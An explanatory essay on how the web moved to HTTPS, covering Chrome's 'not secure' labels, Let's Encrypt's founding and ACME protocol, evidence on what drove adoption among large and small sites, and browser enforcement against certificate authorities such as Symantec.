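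A commenter on Techdirt's *Chrome Security Team Considers Marking All HTTP Pages As 'Non-Secure'* (2014) called it "a horrific notion" to make purely informational sites look bad or dangerous. He had a point about the wording, because "not secure" accurately describes the connection but a visitor could easily take it as a judgement on the site.

Igor Bukanov, a developer, pointed out that free certificates would not help a site full of old pages with videos embedded over HTTP, because browsers would block the videos if the site switched to HTTPS. He wanted an encrypted kind of HTTP that would show the same warnings as ordinary HTTP but let such pages keep working. Palmer refused, because an insecure script on a page can interfere with everything else on it. He called this a collective action problem, in which each site had to wait for others to encrypt first. He suggested that site owners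 ask their video providers to offer HTTPS. Since 2020 Chrome has eased the problem a little by automatically requesting some embedded items, such as images, over HTTPS.

Some old sites have no owner left to move them to HTTPS. Palmer argued in 2014 that HTTP sites would still work, and they do, but he was defending a proposal to label them as non-secure. Since 2026, visitors have had to click past a warning before seeing an abandoned HTTP site at all. The warning is fair, since an attacker can alter an archived page as easily as a new one, but it can't get a site without an owner moved to HTTPS.

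Christian Heutger complained that with free certificates for everyone he could be "phished" and "scammed" over an encrypted connection. He wanted browsers to reserve their best mark for sites with extended validation certificates, for which an authority also checks who runs the site. Palmer replied that with HTTPS a visitor had to trust only the site, instead of the site and every network along the way, which he called "a huge win". He also doubted that extended validation checked as much as Heutger hoped, and said that nothing harder to get than an ordinary certificate could spread across the whole web. Heutger was right that people would misread a "Secure" label, and Google removed it four years later.

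HTTPS can make browsing slower where many people share a slow connection. If thirty pupils at a rural school with a slow satellite link open the same encyclopedia article over HTTP, a server at the school can download it once and hand out copies. Over HTTPS the server cannot read the article, so the school has to download it thirty times. Google replied, on Chromium's page about the proposal, that site operators worried about load could use cheap or free content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site on servers around the world. That helps the encyclopedia, but those copies are still at the far end of the school's satellite link.

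Google also mentioned tools for organisations that need tight control of their internet access. A school could, for example, install its own certificate authority on every computer, so that its server could decrypt pages and store them. But the school could then read everything its pupils did online, including their email, and it would need someone skilled enough to run the system safely. Google never really answered this objection, and decided that protecting everyone else justified the problems this caused for places like these.

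Eduardo Robles Elvira, a web developer who supported Palmer's proposal, was the first to reply. He warned that unless certificates became free and easy to get, Google would "make some webmasters angry". Palmer agreed completely. He mentioned Let's Encrypt, a project that had not yet issued any certificates to the public, and promised that the Chrome team would watch HTTPS adoption closely before changing what users saw.

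## How did Let's Encrypt make HTTPS cheap enough to demand?

Certificates were neither free nor easy to get when Robles Elvira warned that Google would anger webmasters unless that changed. In mid-2015 the five largest CAs that sold certificates charged an average of $178 a year to cover one website name, from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec. A wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain, averaged $766. These prices come from *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, most of them members of the team that started the service.

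Paying more bought little that a visitor would notice. Browsers treated all certificates that proved control of a domain alike, so CAs added extras such as vulnerability scans and warranties, and buyers turned to review sites to compare them. One CA, StartCom, had given free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to revoke them. When Heartbleed exposed private keys, owners who had paid nothing had to pay to cancel a certificate that a thief might be able to use.

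### Getting a certificate by hand

After choosing a certificate authority (CA), the owner of a small site had to type commands to create a pair of keys and a signing request, a file containing the public key and the site's name. The owner sent the request to the CA, paid, and followed its instructions for proving control of the domain. The certificate sometimes took days to arrive. The owner then had to edit the web server's settings to use it and the extra certificates that linked it to the CA's root.

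Installation alone often took administrators more than an hour, according to usability studies that Aas and colleagues cite. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in a 2015 test that an experienced administrator needed one to three hours for the whole job, according to ISRG's *2019 Annual Report* (2019). Many people blindly copied commands from a tutorial. A 2013 study found that only 45 percent of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and that about 13 percent were set up so badly that some browsers could not open the site.

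The owner had to repeat most of this when the certificate expired, usually after a year or so. Owners let about 20 percent of trusted certificates lapse. Browsers at the time warned about expired certificates but not about HTTP, so an owner who encrypted a site and forgot to renew the certificate could lose more customers than one who had stayed on HTTP.

### Two teams and a borrowed root

In 2012 Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at EFF were leading work on a protocol for issuing and renewing certificates automatically. Meanwhile, at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla were leading a team that wanted to create a free, automated certificate authority (CA). When the teams found out about each other, they merged their projects. In May 2013 they set up a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the new CA.

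Let's Encrypt's founders chose a nonprofit because it would have no owners or profit motive and would have to be fairly open about its work. They thought this would keep it stable and trustworthy over the long term. A company could have given certificates away until millions of sites depended on it, then started to charge.

The new CA also needed browsers to trust it. It could apply to join their root stores, but the new root might take years to reach most devices, particularly Android phones. ISRG looked into buying a root that browsers already trusted, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million, and made a few offers but never bought one.

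In October 2014 Let's Encrypt reached a deal with IdenTrust, an established CA whose root Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust used its root to sign a certificate for Let's Encrypt, an arrangement known as cross-signing. Browsers that did not yet trust Let's Encrypt directly could then verify a website's certificate by following the signatures through Let's Encrypt to IdenTrust. IdenTrust also provided data centres that met the auditors' requirements. Aas, who has run ISRG since its founding, recalled in a tenth-anniversary post for ISRG (2025) that the arrangement had no precedent and that IdenTrust had little reason to take an interest. He said Let's Encrypt could not have launched its trusted service without the deal.

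ISRG announced Let's Encrypt on 18 November 2014, a few weeks before Palmer posted his proposal about marking HTTP pages. Let's Encrypt issued its first trusted certificate in September 2015 and opened to the public on 3 December. All the major browser and operating system makers had accepted ISRG's own root certificate by August 2018.

Cross-signing spared Let's Encrypt the problem that Ozment and Schechter described, in which early adopters gain nothing until others follow. DANE, a rival design published in 2012, let domain owners vouch for their own keys through the internet's naming system. But servers gained nothing from DANE until browsers supported it, and browser makers had no reason to support it while hardly any servers used it. As of 2019, no major browser supported it. Let's Encrypt issued ordinary certificates, so sites could use them immediately without anyone updating a browser.

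### How example.org gets its certificate

The protocol that came out of this work is ACME, the Automated Certificate Management Environment. The server's owner installs an ACME client, a program that deals with the CA on the owner's behalf. For a site called example.org, it works like this:

1. **Account key.** The client creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt. It signs its later requests with the private one, so it needs no password.
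2. **Order.** The client asks for a certificate for example.org.
3. **Challenge.** Let's Encrypt sends back a random value, called a token, and a list of ways to prove control of the name.
4. **Proof of control.** The client chooses the HTTP challenge, puts a file containing the token at an agreed address on example.org, and reports that it is ready. Let's Encrypt then fetches the file. A stranger who asked for a certificate for example.org would get a token too, but would normally have no way to put it on the site.
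5. **Issuance.** The client creates a second pair of keys, for the website itself, and sends the public key in a signing request. Let's Encrypt signs a certificate that ties this key to example.org. The private key never leaves the server.
6. **Installation.** ACME's job ends with the certificate, but some clients go further. Certbot, which EFF wrote, edits the settings of common web servers such as Apache and Nginx, tests the result, and undoes its changes if a test fails.
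7. **Renewal.** ACME has no separate procedure for this. Before the certificate expires, the client simply orders a new one.

The owner can instead prove control by putting the token in the domain's DNS records, the public entries that tell computers where to find a name. Let's Encrypt requires this method for wildcard certificates, because someone who can change those records controls every name under the domain. Clients completed 266 million challenges in the 90 days before 22 September 2019, 86 percent over HTTP and 13 percent through DNS.

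Let's Encrypt employees cannot issue certificates by hand or make exceptions. This prevents a common source of error at other CAs and stops fraudsters from persuading an employee to issue a certificate. But the software can still rely on a wrong assumption. One early challenge asked a server to present a special certificate containing the random value, and it assumed that hosting companies would not let customers upload certificates for names they did not own. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that many hosts allowed this, so a customer could obtain a certificate for another site on the same host. Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge at once, brought it back only for hosts known to be safe, and eventually replaced it.

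### Why ninety days

Other certificate authorities issued certificates for a year or more, but Let's Encrypt limited its certificates to 90 days. Few people want to repeat an hour's work every three months, so most would let software renew their certificates. Anyone who couldn't automate renewal could still do it by hand, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says that getting everyone onto HTTPS mattered more than encouraging automation.

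Short certificate lifetimes also limit the damage from a stolen key. A CA can revoke the certificate, but some browsers do not check for revocation. Even in those browsers, a thief can use the key only until the certificate expires, unless the owner renews with the same key, as many did after Heartbleed.

Let's Encrypt's reliance on automation seems to have worked. In early 2019, 2.2 percent of the top million sites that used Let's Encrypt were serving expired certificates, compared with 3.9 percent of all HTTPS sites, even though Let's Encrypt certificates had to be renewed at least four times as often. Administrators who choose an automated CA may be more attentive, but even they would find it hard to renew certificates that often by hand.

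Let's Encrypt is now shortening lifetimes further, ahead of an industry-wide limit that takes effect in 2029:

| Date | Certificates from Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | 90 days |
| 2025 | 6 days available to those who ask |
| 13 May 2026 | 45 days available to those who ask |
| 10 February 2027 | 64 days by default |
| 16 February 2028 | 45 days by default |

The dates for 2026 to 2028 come from ISRG's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*. Most site owners will not have to do anything, but some have set their software to renew every 60 days. That schedule leaves four days to notice and fix a failed renewal with a 64-day certificate, and with a 45-day certificate the site would show visitors an error for 15 days in every 60. Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026) relays advice to renew after about two thirds of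 the lifetime, or to use a client that gets its renewal time from Let's Encrypt.

Automation can also help when encryption algorithms have to change. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to adopt newer algorithms faster, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately, according to Kahawatungu's *What is post-quantum cryptography and why does it matter*. Two days later Portnoy and Warren (2026), in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*, said that EFF was preparing Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains. Because Certbot's updates can change a web server's settings automatically, EFF can reach many of those sites through one program, whereas in 2015 each owner would have had to learn of the change and make it themselves.

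### Free and automatic

Other CAs had offered free certificates or some automation, but Aas and colleagues say none had tried to combine them in one service. They argue that each depends on the other.

A free CA has to issue certificates automatically because doing it by hand would cost too much. Let's Encrypt now issues ten million certificates on some days. If an employee spent one minute on each, that would take more than 20,000 people working eight-hour days. According to a Let's Encrypt presentation (2025), it had four engineers and a budget of $1 million in 2015 and served 300,000 domains, or more than $3 per domain. In 2025 it had 12 engineers and $4.5 million for 500 million domains, or less than one cent each.

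Automation is also much less useful if certificates cost money. A site owner who sets up automatic renewal will lose the certificate when the credit card on file expires. A company that hosts a million blogs would pay $69 million a year for certificates at GoDaddy's list price of $69. It would surely negotiate a discount, but it would still have to pay for each blog or charge customers who had not asked for encryption.

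### The hosts did it for their customers

Many small sites lacked HTTPS because their owners could not install a certificate. They rented space from hosting companies that controlled the servers. Some of these companies offered no HTTPS, and others expected customers to obtain and upload their own certificates, which few knew how to do.

By 2019 about 200 hosting providers had built in Let's Encrypt, including Squarespace, OVH and WordPress. The website builder Wix gave all its users HTTPS this way. Customers of such companies could encrypt their sites at no cost because the company had changed the default.

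The effect is clearest in a count of the software that requested certificates in December 2018 and January 2019. Half of the internet addresses making requests used Certbot, which suits people who run their own server, but those requests covered only 11 percent of the domain names. Just 3 percent of the addresses used a plugin for cPanel, the control panel that many hosting companies give their customers, but the plugin's requests covered about half of the names.

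The largest providers that automatically gave certificates to every customer accounted for 34 percent of the names. Most of those names were on the network of Unified Layer, a subsidiary of the group that owned Bluehost and other hosting brands. But customers of big cloud providers such as Amazon generally chose Let's Encrypt themselves.

Automation also helped large organisations. The Bavarian government's IT centre had been renewing 1,500 certificates every year and said in ISRG's 2019 report that the work was now negligible. Some home routers, such as the Fritz!Box, also obtain certificates. The manufacturer gives each router its own name under myfritz.net to use in the certificate, which avoids the problem of many routers sharing addresses like 192.168.0.1.

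### Who paid

ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, not counting donated services, and about two thirds of its budget went to staff. That year's spending was less than a thirtieth of what Microsoft said it cost to halt Windows development in 2002.

Mozilla, EFF, Cisco and the content delivery company Akamai made the first financial commitments in late 2014, which paid for equipment, hosting and the first employees. In 2018 ISRG received 83 percent of its funding from corporate sponsors, 14 percent from grants and major gifts, and 3 percent from individuals. It has since received some public money, including €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to help Let's Encrypt prepare for attacks by quantum computers, according to ISRG.

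Several sponsors had commercial reasons to help. Cisco built Let's Encrypt certificates into some of its products, and OVH, which had a seat on ISRG's board in 2019, used them for its hosting customers. Mozilla also had a board seat, and a Google employee sat on the technical advisory board. So a browser maker was helping pay for free certificates while browsers were beginning to penalise sites that had none. Site owners who resented the penalties could no longer say that browser makers were forcing them to buy certificates, although they still had to spend time on them.

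A subsidy from a browser maker would ordinarily raise suspicion that the company wanted to control who got certificates. The nonprofit's independence probably reduced that suspicion, since Mozilla had only one of the ten seats on the nonprofit's board.

### Certificates for criminals

The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that it issues certificates to phishing sites, as Heutger had feared in 2014. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019, many with certificates from Let's Encrypt.

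Aas and colleagues reply that a CA is in a poor position to police content. It checks a domain when it issues a certificate, but a criminal can put up a fake login page an hour later. It can only deny a certificate to the whole domain, and they ask whether a major news site should lose HTTPS because one advert on one page contained malware. Browsers and search engines can see individual pages and warn about them. Let's Encrypt used to check Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, but stopped for these reasons.

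The reply is convincing about content but weaker about names, because a CA does see the name when someone requests a certificate for an address that closely imitates a bank's. However, automatically refusing such names would also block innocent ones, and a criminal could go to another CA. The founders also point out that the spread of HTTPS let browsers drop their reassuring marks on encrypted pages.

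### Proof that an attacker can fake

The founders of Let's Encrypt had heard two complaints about the certificate system, that it was too hard to use and that it was insecure anyway. They decided that the difficulty was more serious because it kept so many sites on HTTP. They admit that Let's Encrypt did not make certificates much harder to forge. Browsers accept a certificate from any CA in their root store, so an attacker who wants one for a bank's website can try the most careless CA, however well Let's Encrypt does its work.

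Let's Encrypt's own check is also vulnerable, because the site may not yet have a certificate when Let's Encrypt fetches the token from example.org, so the request travels over plain HTTP. Someone who controls a network near the server, or who can misdirect internet traffic bound for it, can answer with the right token and receive a valid certificate. An attacker in a café cannot do this because the request does not pass through the café.

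In 2019 Let's Encrypt was experimenting with checks from several networks at once, so that an attacker would have to intercept most of them. Domain owners can also name the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domain, and watch the public logs for certificates they did not request. The founders concluded that there "may be no easy solution", because a site applying for its first certificate has no earlier one to prove its identity with.

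### Dependence on one issuer

Let's Encrypt reached 500 million active domains on 20 November 2024, which was 59.1 percent of all websites by the survey firm W3Techs' count (ISRG, 2024). A year later, Aas (2025) reported in *A Note from our Executive Director* that the total had passed 700 million, but added that Let's Encrypt could not claim all the credit for the spread of HTTPS.

Let's Encrypt is so large that a mistake there affects a great many sites. In March 2020 it discovered that it had broken the industry's rules on nearly three million certificates, and their owners had to renew them very quickly. ISRG (2022) described its answer as "agility and resilience", on the assumption that such incidents will happen again. Because Let's Encrypt can tell clients when to renew, it can bring millions of renewals forward without anyone having to read an email.

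Because ACME is an open standard, site owners can also switch to another CA fairly easily, if one is available. According to Kozlov, who works for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Google started a CA in 2017 that issues free certificates and, like Let's Encrypt, needed an older CA to cross-sign for it, in Google's case GlobalSign.

Cloudflare announced in autumn 2026 that it would open a free public CA using ACME, according to Linuxiac's *Cloudflare Is Building a Free Public CA to Rival Let’s Encrypt* (2026). Cloudflare argues that a serious failure at Let's Encrypt could disrupt much of the internet because no CA of comparable size could take over. It has agreed to buy a GlobalSign root that browsers have trusted since 2012, the kind of purchase ISRG tried and failed to make. Site owners with suitable software could switch to the new CA by changing only the address their ACME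 client contacts.

More than 20 percent of the world's web traffic already passes through Cloudflare, according to *Cloudflare начнет бесплатно выдавать TLS-сертификаты* (2026), so sites that use its network and switch to its certificates would depend on one company for both traffic and certificates. Cloudflare has not given a launch date for the certificates, and it still needs approval from the major browser and operating system makers.

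## Which of these pushes moved websites to HTTPS?

Chrome's HTTPS share rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent by about 2020 and has hardly risen since, according to Thompson and colleagues. Over those five years, Google put increasing pressure on HTTP sites and Let's Encrypt gave away certificates. These two pushes don't account for the whole move to HTTPS, because some large sites had switched before either began. The pushes also seem to have worked on different kinds of site.

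### The curve and the calendar

Google publishes Chrome's HTTPS share for each operating system. 18F, a US government technology team, noted the figures for January 2017, and Aas and colleagues noted those for May 2019.

| Date | HTTPS share of Chrome page loads | What site owners faced |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | A small reward in Google's search ranking; free certificates for everyone from December |
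| January 2017 | 45% on Android, 53% on Windows | "Not secure" starts to appear on HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers |
| February 2018 | Over 68% on Android and Windows, over 78% on Macs and Chrome OS | Google announces the label for every HTTP page |
| May 2019 | 72–95% | The label has been on every HTTP page for ten months |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | The same label |

About three fifths of the rise in HTTPS use in Chrome between 2015 and 2020 came before Google announced, in February 2018, that Chrome would label every HTTP page from that July. Measured from the bottom of the 2015 range to the bottom of the 2020 range, the rise was 65 points, 38 of them before the announcement. Measured from top to top, it was 54 points, 33 of them before the announcement.

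The label may still have mattered. Chrome had been marking pages with password forms for a year by then, and anyone who had read Palmer's 2014 proposal knew what Google was planning. If owners encrypted early to avoid a label, their sites would have raised HTTPS use before the label appeared.

### Page loads and websites

Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, measured both what people browsed and what websites offered. The researchers, who worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, used telemetry (usage statistics that browsers send to their makers) covering billions of page loads in Chrome, and they also scanned servers. In February 2017 most desktop browsing used HTTPS. Yet of about a million sites on a popularity list compiled by the company Alexa, only 40 percent offered HTTPS at all, and only 10 percent sent visitors to it automatically. (The paper's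 text gives 17 percent for the latter in one place, but its tables say 10.)

Both results can be true because people do most of their browsing on a few sites. Suppose someone uses ten sites, and only a search engine and a social network have HTTPS. If she opens 70 pages on those two and 30 on the other eight, 70 percent of her page loads use HTTPS, although 80 percent of her sites lack it. HTTPS support was in fact less common among less popular sites, falling from 87 percent of Alexa's top 100 sites to 70 percent of the top 1,000 and 51 percent of the top 100,000.

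The same effect produced some odd results. In Tuvalu, 90 percent of Chrome page loads used HTTPS, perhaps because there were few local websites and people spent their time on Google and Facebook. On Android, fewer than half of Chrome page loads used HTTPS, because many people use apps for search and social media and the browser for smaller sites.

Even page loads are hard to count. Felt and colleagues imagined two people who search Google for cats and read the same nine HTTP pages. One opens each result in a new tab, so she loads Google once and 10 percent of her page loads use HTTPS. The other presses the back button after each result and loads Google again each time, so about 50 percent of his page loads use HTTPS.

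Measures of HTTPS use still differ depending on which traffic is counted. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports, using Cloudflare's data, that 98.6 percent of requests from people used HTTPS, compared with 87.8 percent of requests from bots.

Chrome's curve therefore shows how well protected its users are. Counting websites, with large and small ones counted separately, is a better way to find out who persuaded their owners to switch.

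### Large sites moved early

Gmail made HTTPS its default in January 2010, and Twitter announced a similar change in February 2012. Let's Encrypt did not exist yet, and Chrome did not yet warn users about HTTP pages.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor, that showed governments monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016), a master's thesis about Let's Encrypt, treated this monitoring as the main reason ordinary websites needed encryption. Felt and colleagues also traced the industry's HTTPS campaigns to public reports of surveillance and tampering. Neither measured how many sites moved because of the disclosures, which would be hard because everyone learned of them at the same time. The disclosures came too late to explain the founding of Let's Encrypt, but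 they probably helped the project find allies.

Large sites then moved quickly. Of the 100 leading non-Google sites that Google tracked, 24 used HTTPS by default in February 2016 and 44 did in February 2017. Much of that gain came from sites that already worked over HTTPS and began sending everyone to it, so the price of a certificate cannot have held those sites back. Felt and colleagues credited growing public demand and sites' wish to use features that browsers reserved for HTTPS, such as service workers. Several of these researchers worked for companies that had imposed those restrictions, and they did not report asking the sites why they switched.

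Let's Encrypt had almost no direct part in moving the largest websites to HTTPS. Aas and colleagues found that none of Alexa's top 100 sites used one of its certificates until 2019. The first they mention is the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, which switched to Let's Encrypt in July of that year.

In early 2017, a year before Google announced a label for every HTTP page, Felt and colleagues predicted that desktop browsing would be largely HTTPS within two years at current rates. They were roughly right. But they expected the remaining large sites to "feel pressured to meet the changing industry standard", so their prediction doesn't show what would have happened without pressure from browsers. They thought small sites would need five more years unless some tool, hosting service or campaign made a breakthrough.

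### Small sites followed their hosts

Mirian and colleagues looked for such a breakthrough. On 31 August 2017 they scanned Alexa's list of the top million sites and found working HTTPS on 60 percent of the 10,000 most popular but only 45 percent of the rest. They then looked for differences between the small sites that had HTTPS and those that didn't.

Server software was one possible explanation. Certbot worked only with some kinds of server, so sites on those servers might have been more likely to use HTTPS. The researchers calculated the mutual information between a site's server software and its use of HTTPS. This measure is 0 if knowing one tells you nothing about the other and 1 if it tells you the other exactly. For smaller sites it was 0.003. Evidently Certbot did little for owners who had never heard of it. A site's age was also a poor predictor of HTTPS use, so the move did not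 come from new sites replacing old ones.

The hosting company mattered much more. The researchers opened accounts with eight providers and built a website on each to see what a small customer would experience.

| Where the site ran | Share of smaller sites | Those with working HTTPS | What a new customer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 9.4% | 80.6% | Free and automatic |
| Amazon | 5.8% | 60.0% | Mostly free, but the customer set it up |
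| OVH | 3.4% | 49.2% | Free and automatic |
| Google | 2.8% | 59.2% | Free, and automatic on some services |
| GoDaddy | 2.4% | 23.8% | Not on the cheapest plan; often an extra fee |
| The owner's own servers | 2.4% | 25.4% | The owner did everything |

Cloudflare's HTTPS rate was 57 points higher than GoDaddy's, but defaults don't explain the whole gap. Some people may choose Cloudflare because they care about security. OVH also gave every new customer HTTPS, and its rate was 31 points lower than Cloudflare's, perhaps because many of its sites predated the offer.

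Still, customers' own diligence probably doesn't explain everything. At most providers, popular sites, which tend to have technical staff, were well ahead of small ones. On Cloudflare, small sites were slightly ahead, at 80.6 percent against 77.3 percent, as one would expect if Cloudflare had done the work for both.

Cost mattered too. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free, had issued 17 percent of the certificates on smaller sites and 4 percent of those on popular ones. Among sites that changed certificate authority, 29 percent of the smaller ones switched to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7 percent of the popular ones.

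Mirian and colleagues estimated that if the 20 largest hosts moved all their customers to HTTPS, the share of smaller sites using it would rise from 40 to 69 percent. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting point as 45 percent, which would make the gain 24 points instead of 29. Even 24 appears too high, given the paper's figures for individual hosts. The ten largest hosts' customers without HTTPS made up about 13 percent of all smaller sites, and the next ten hosts served about 8 percent. Even if none of the sites on those next ten hosts had HTTPS, converting all 20 hosts would have added only about 21 points, though that is still a large gain from persuading 20 companies.

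Some hosting companies had already begun moving sites to HTTPS. Aertsen found that hosts accounted for 68 percent of Let's Encrypt's growth in its first year, and that three of them accounted for 47 percent. But he could confirm its certificates on only about 2 percent of the world's registered domains. The HTTPS share of desktop browsing rose by more than ten points in 2016, and Let's Encrypt can have contributed very little to that rise, because it was small and used mostly by little-visited sites.

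### The same 141,000 sites, 2015 to 2019

Popularity lists change all the time, so a rising HTTPS share may partly reflect new sites replacing old ones. Aas and colleagues avoided this problem by following 141,000 domains that were in Alexa's top million at all five checks.

| Date | Domains without TLS | Domains using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | None shown |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
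| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

The share of domains in the group without TLS fell from 44 percent to 14 percent. Nearly 5,900 of the domains that had lacked TLS had adopted it by January 2016. Let's Encrypt had been open to the public for only a month by then and protected only 330, so free certificates contributed almost nothing to the first part of the decline.

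About three quarters of the fall came before January 2018. It was fastest in the 11 months before that date, when 38 percent of the domains still without TLS acquired it. Chrome and Firefox had both begun to warn about password forms on HTTP pages at the start of 2017, which may explain the speed, but Let's Encrypt was also spreading quickly. In 2018, the year Chrome labelled every HTTP page, 32 percent of the remaining domains moved, so adoption did not speed up with the wider label. The label may have had little effect, or it may have kept adoption from slowing more as only the most reluctant owners were left.

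By January 2019, 41,780 fewer domains lacked TLS, and 30,229 used Let's Encrypt. Even if all of the latter had moved straight from HTTP, other certificate authorities would still account for more than a quarter of the fall. But Aas and colleagues report that 75 percent of the long-established sites using Let's Encrypt had previously had a certificate from another authority. If that share applies here, Let's Encrypt brought in only about 7,600 of these domains, or 18 percent of the fall. This estimate is probably too low, because the 75 percent refers to 94,000 sites, three times as many as the chart shows using Let's Encrypt, and the paper does not explain the difference.

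These were also unusually durable and popular sites, whose owners could often afford a certificate. Aas and colleagues say that, among sites of all sizes, most of those using Let's Encrypt were new to HTTPS.

Let's Encrypt's share of connections was much smaller than its share of websites. In 2019 it had issued more valid certificates than all its competitors combined. Among people using the test version of Firefox, its certificates protected only 3.7 percent of new encrypted connections that September, up from 0.44 percent in March 2017. Certificates from the authorities used by the ten most popular sites protected most of the connections.

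### An order with a deadline

In June 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS on all their public websites and to turn on HSTS, the setting that tells browsers never to use HTTP for a site. 18F scanned about 1,000 federal domains roughly every week from then until January 2017. The share with HSTS rose from 2 to 43 percent, jumping sharply in December 2016 as the order's deadline arrived.

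Other websites are a useful comparison for federal sites because they faced the same browser warnings and news about surveillance and had access to the same free certificates. Felt and colleagues found that HSTS use among Alexa's million sites rose only from 1 to 3 percent between April 2016 and February 2017. The share of government sites supporting ordinary HTTPS also rose from a minority to a majority, while only about 33 percent of the Alexa sites supported it in October 2016, roughly where government sites had started.

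18F concluded that the order had been essential, though its own colleagues had helped agencies carry it out. Federal agencies also have more technical staff than the typical small website, and results were weaker across some 26,000 subdomains, many of them forgotten or used only for testing. But none of this explains the jump just before the deadline. That jump is the clearest evidence that any one push moved websites, although it covers a tiny part of the web, and the White House had an authority over its agencies that Google lacked over private websites.

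### Why nobody can divide up the credit

The other pushes lack such a comparison group. Chrome showed its label on every HTTP site on nearly the same day. Google had also announced the label months ahead, so comparing the weeks before and after is misleading.

The warnings were meant to spread HTTPS, but the spread of HTTPS also helped to produce the warnings, because Google waited for HTTPS to become common before making each one stronger. A chart of the two rising together would look much the same whichever had the larger effect on the other.

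The pushes also depended on each other. The owner of the made-up hobby shop encrypted his site only once he had both Chrome's penalty to avoid and a free certificate to use, so we can't assign a percentage of his move to Chrome.

Small effects can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in HTTPS use. Felt and colleagues found that people used HTTPS more on weekdays than at weekends, and less over Christmas on some systems, probably because work sites were more likely to have it. When Firefox 136 began trying HTTPS first for all its users in 2025, the share of requests using HTTPS rose by at least 1.5 percent, but Mozilla's *https first in firefox 136* (2025) warned about seasonal effects. The rise also required no website to change, because the browser was using encryption that sites already offered.

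Firefox again showed how much defaults matter. It had long offered a stricter optional mode, but *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about two million people had ever turned it on, and a third of them turned it off again. The paper's data came from more than 140 million Firefox users.

A better study would compare sites that received the same change at different times, and hosting companies offer the best chance to do this. If one host turned on free certificates for all its customers in March 2016 and a similar host did so a year later, researchers could compare the two groups of customers during that year. Most customers would not have chosen the date, so their interest in security would matter less than it does in a comparison of Cloudflare and GoDaddy. Monthly scans of the Alexa sites exist from August 2015, so researchers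 would mainly need a reliable list of the dates on which each host switched. They would also have to check that the two groups had been adopting HTTPS at the same pace beforehand.

Chrome's labels allow a weaker version of this test, because Chrome labeled pages with password forms in January 2017 and the simplest pages only in July 2018. Suppose that during 2017 HTTPS rose from 50 to 70 percent among sites with a login and from 40 to 52 percent among similar sites without one. The test would credit the label with 8 points, the difference between gains of 20 and 12. But sites with logins had better reasons to encrypt anyway, and Firefox introduced its own password warning at about the same time. Google reported a drop in visits to unencrypted forms after its first label, but without a comparison group.

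### What each push probably did

Most of the early rise in Chrome's curve probably came from large companies' own decisions, with some help from browsers withholding features from sites without HTTPS. Those companies could easily pay for certificates, and many had already done part of the technical work.

Let's Encrypt and the hosts that adopted it probably did the most for small sites. There is good evidence of which sites moved, and the mechanism is clear, since a host that installs certificates for all its customers encrypts their sites even if they have never heard of HTTPS. These moves hardly show in the curve because each site has so few visitors. But without them, Google would have had to label the sites of millions of owners who had no affordable way to remove the label.

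Chrome's labels plausibly mattered most to sites in between, such as shops, local newspapers and firms with a customer login, whose owners could have switched but kept putting it off. The speed of change in 2017 is consistent with that, although nobody has measured the effect. The timing offers less support for an effect from the July 2018 label.

The evidence is weakest for the search reward. More than ten years after Google introduced it, Kerschbaumer and colleagues wrote only that it "presumably" helped.

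## How do browser makers enforce rules on certificate authorities, and who can refuse?

Google took twelve years to go from a small search ranking boost for HTTPS sites to a warning before every HTTP site, because millions of site owners each had to decide whether to switch. Certificate authorities (CAs) get much less time to comply with new rules, because there are few of them and they all depend on being included in the root stores.

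A CA sells signatures that browsers accept. To drop a CA, Google only has to edit Chrome's root store, a list in its own software. Chrome users then see a full-page warning instead of that CA's customers' sites. The site owners can switch to another CA, often within minutes, and have little reason to come back.

### Symantec

In 2017 Symantec owned some of the best-known CA brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. That January a post to a Mozilla mailing list drew attention to some questionable Symantec certificates. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), an investigation then revealed that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security deficiencies at those organisations. Symantec had also had an earlier incident of this kind in 2015.

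In March Ryan Sleevi, an engineer on the Chrome team, said that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates and that Chrome would gradually stop trusting all its existing ones. Symantec objected strongly, as CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017) recorded. Symantec, Google and others in the industry argued in public until late July, when Google settled on a plan for an independent company to issue Symantec's certificates while Symantec rebuilt its own systems. Symantec chose DigiCert, a competitor, but then decided to sell it the whole business instead of rebuilding, and left the market before Chrome had carried out any stage of the plan.

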